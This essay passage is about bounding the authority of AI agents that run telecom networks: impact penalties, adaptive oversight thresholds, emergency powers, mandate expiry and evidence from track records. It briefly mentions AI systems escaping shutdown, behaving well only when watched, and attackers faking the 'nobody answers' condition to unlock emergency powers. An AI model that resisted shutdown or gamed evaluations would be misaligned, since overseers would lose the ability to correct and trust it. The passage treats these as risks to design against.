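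The usual solution is a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it but penalises only harmful effects. To catch delayed effects, designers simulate what would follow from the action and from doing nothing. On a network, this means the baseline is also a forecast and can be wrong. Doing nothing can also change the network, for instance when a temporary setting expires because the system didn't confirm it.

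The absolute value in the formula is also a problem, because it penalises gains as well as losses. If the Bordeaux link is about to overflow, rerouting improves what the system could do for customers in Bordeaux, and the penalty treats that improvement as a side effect. Penalising only losses would avoid this. But Turner and colleagues count gains deliberately, because a system that escapes being switched off gains ability compared with one that doesn't, and they want the penalty to discourage that.

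Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the *Q* values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust *λ* after each action:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*).

Here *α* is the average loss the operator will accept and *η* controls how fast *λ* adjusts. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to offset one with a loss of 1. Overman and Bayati prove that this adjustment keeps the long-run average loss at or below *α*, provided that doing nothing is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

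An operator facing a likely overflow can't assume that doing nothing is harmless. Overman and Bayati also warn that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Months of harmless link-cost changes would steadily loosen the limit, so it would be at its loosest when a rare failure came.

### Emergencies with nobody to ask

The earlier ambulance case is a test for any limit on a mandate. A link carrying emergency calls is about to overflow, and nobody answers the phone. The operator could forbid all action, allow a short list of reversible actions, or let the system do whatever it judges necessary.

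Suppose there are ten such alarms a year, only one is real, and an unresolved emergency costs $1 million. These figures and those below are invented, and each use of a power costs the same whether or not the alarm is real.

| Rule | Cost of each use | Real emergencies resolved | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | None | 0% | $1,000,000 |
| Short list | $5,000 | 60% | 10 × $5,000 + 0.4 × $1 million = $450,000 |
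| General power | $50,000 | 90% | 10 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $1 million = $600,000 |

The result depends on the number of false alarms. If the system raised only the one real alarm, general power would cost $150,000 a year and the short list $405,000. Even with the false alarms, general power would be cheaper if each use cost less than $35,000. But nobody can estimate that cost with much confidence, because a general power covers actions nobody has thought of yet.

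The best argument for a total ban is that someone can fake the condition that gives the system its authority. If the system gains authority whenever it can't reach an engineer, an attacker can trigger this by blocking its messages, and a broken ticketing system can trigger it by accident. Smith and Pai's monitoring-only rule avoids this problem, but it can cause longer outages, which are much harder to accept for ambulance calls than for ordinary traffic.

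A short list of actions seems best for emergency calls, if engineers have tested each one. The system could give these calls priority over other traffic on the crowded link, and remove the priority later. Buying capacity is not reversible, but the operator can make it nearly so by agreeing an hourly rate with another carrier in advance and setting a limit of, say, $500. A separate program should confirm that nobody has answered, and the action should end after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. Ordinary software could carry out a list with such specific conditions, without an AI's judgement.

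### Mandates that expire

Emergency powers should last minutes, but everyday mandates also go out of date. An instruction to keep delay low can remain in force after the contract that made delay important has ended, and the person who wrote the instruction may have left the company.

Smith and Pai require operators to review an agent's rules before deployment, after an incident and after any significant change in its abilities, including a new AI model. They also recommend a yearly review. But the agent keeps its authority if a review is missed, whereas a mandate with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it.

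Customers may suffer if a system stops managing a busy network because a manager forgot to renew its mandate. When a mandate expires, the system should therefore lose only its power to make changes. It should leave working routes alone and continue to give advice. An operator with hundreds of mandates may renew them as carelessly as people click through permission prompts. It would help to require a short statement with each renewal, covering what the system did under the mandate and whether the operator still wants the goal.

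A software update can be a stronger reason to end a mandate than the passage of time. If a supplier replaces the forecasting model in March, a mandate approved in January covers a system that the operator never assessed. Ending the mandate automatically when the model is replaced, or limiting the system to giving advice until someone renews the mandate, would prevent this.

### Earning a wider mandate

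Both sides of the dispute would start with a narrow mandate. Under Smith and Pai's defaults, an agent can't make repairs and runs only as a rehearsal, and an operator has to change two separate settings before it can act. Nokia recommends starting with narrow, valuable tasks in advisory mode, then allowing limited changes once the operator has proved in live use that it can observe, trace and reverse them.

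A record of success is good evidence about common mistakes but poor evidence about rare ones. If a system makes *n* independent changes with no serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 such changes, this upper limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 changes without a serious failure, or more than eight years at ten changes a day.

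If a system saves $100 with each change but causes a $5 million outage once in 10,000 changes, its operator loses an average of $400 per change, because the expected cost of outages is $500 per change. Yet the system has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making 1,000 changes without an outage, and most operators would widen its mandate after such a record.

Real records are even less informative than this calculation suggests, because changes on similar evenings aren't independent. A record from a quiet summer includes few tests of how the system handles winter storms. A record under a narrow mandate is also weak evidence of how the system would act under a wider one. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an agent with greater reach will encounter different decisions, so a thousand good link-cost changes don't show how the system would negotiate with a carrier.

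Operators can create some of the missing evidence by staging rare events, such as simulated cable cuts. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by other economists to mix tests with real tasks so that an AI can't tell them apart, which makes it harder for a misaligned system to behave well only when watched. But a simulation covers only the failures that somebody imagined, so limits on the worst possible damage should stay in place even after a long run of success.

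A serious failure is more informative than a run of successes. If serious failures occurred once in 10,000 changes, the chance of seeing one in the first 300 would be only about 3%. An operator that sees one that early has good reason to narrow the mandate at once, even if the other 299 changes went well.
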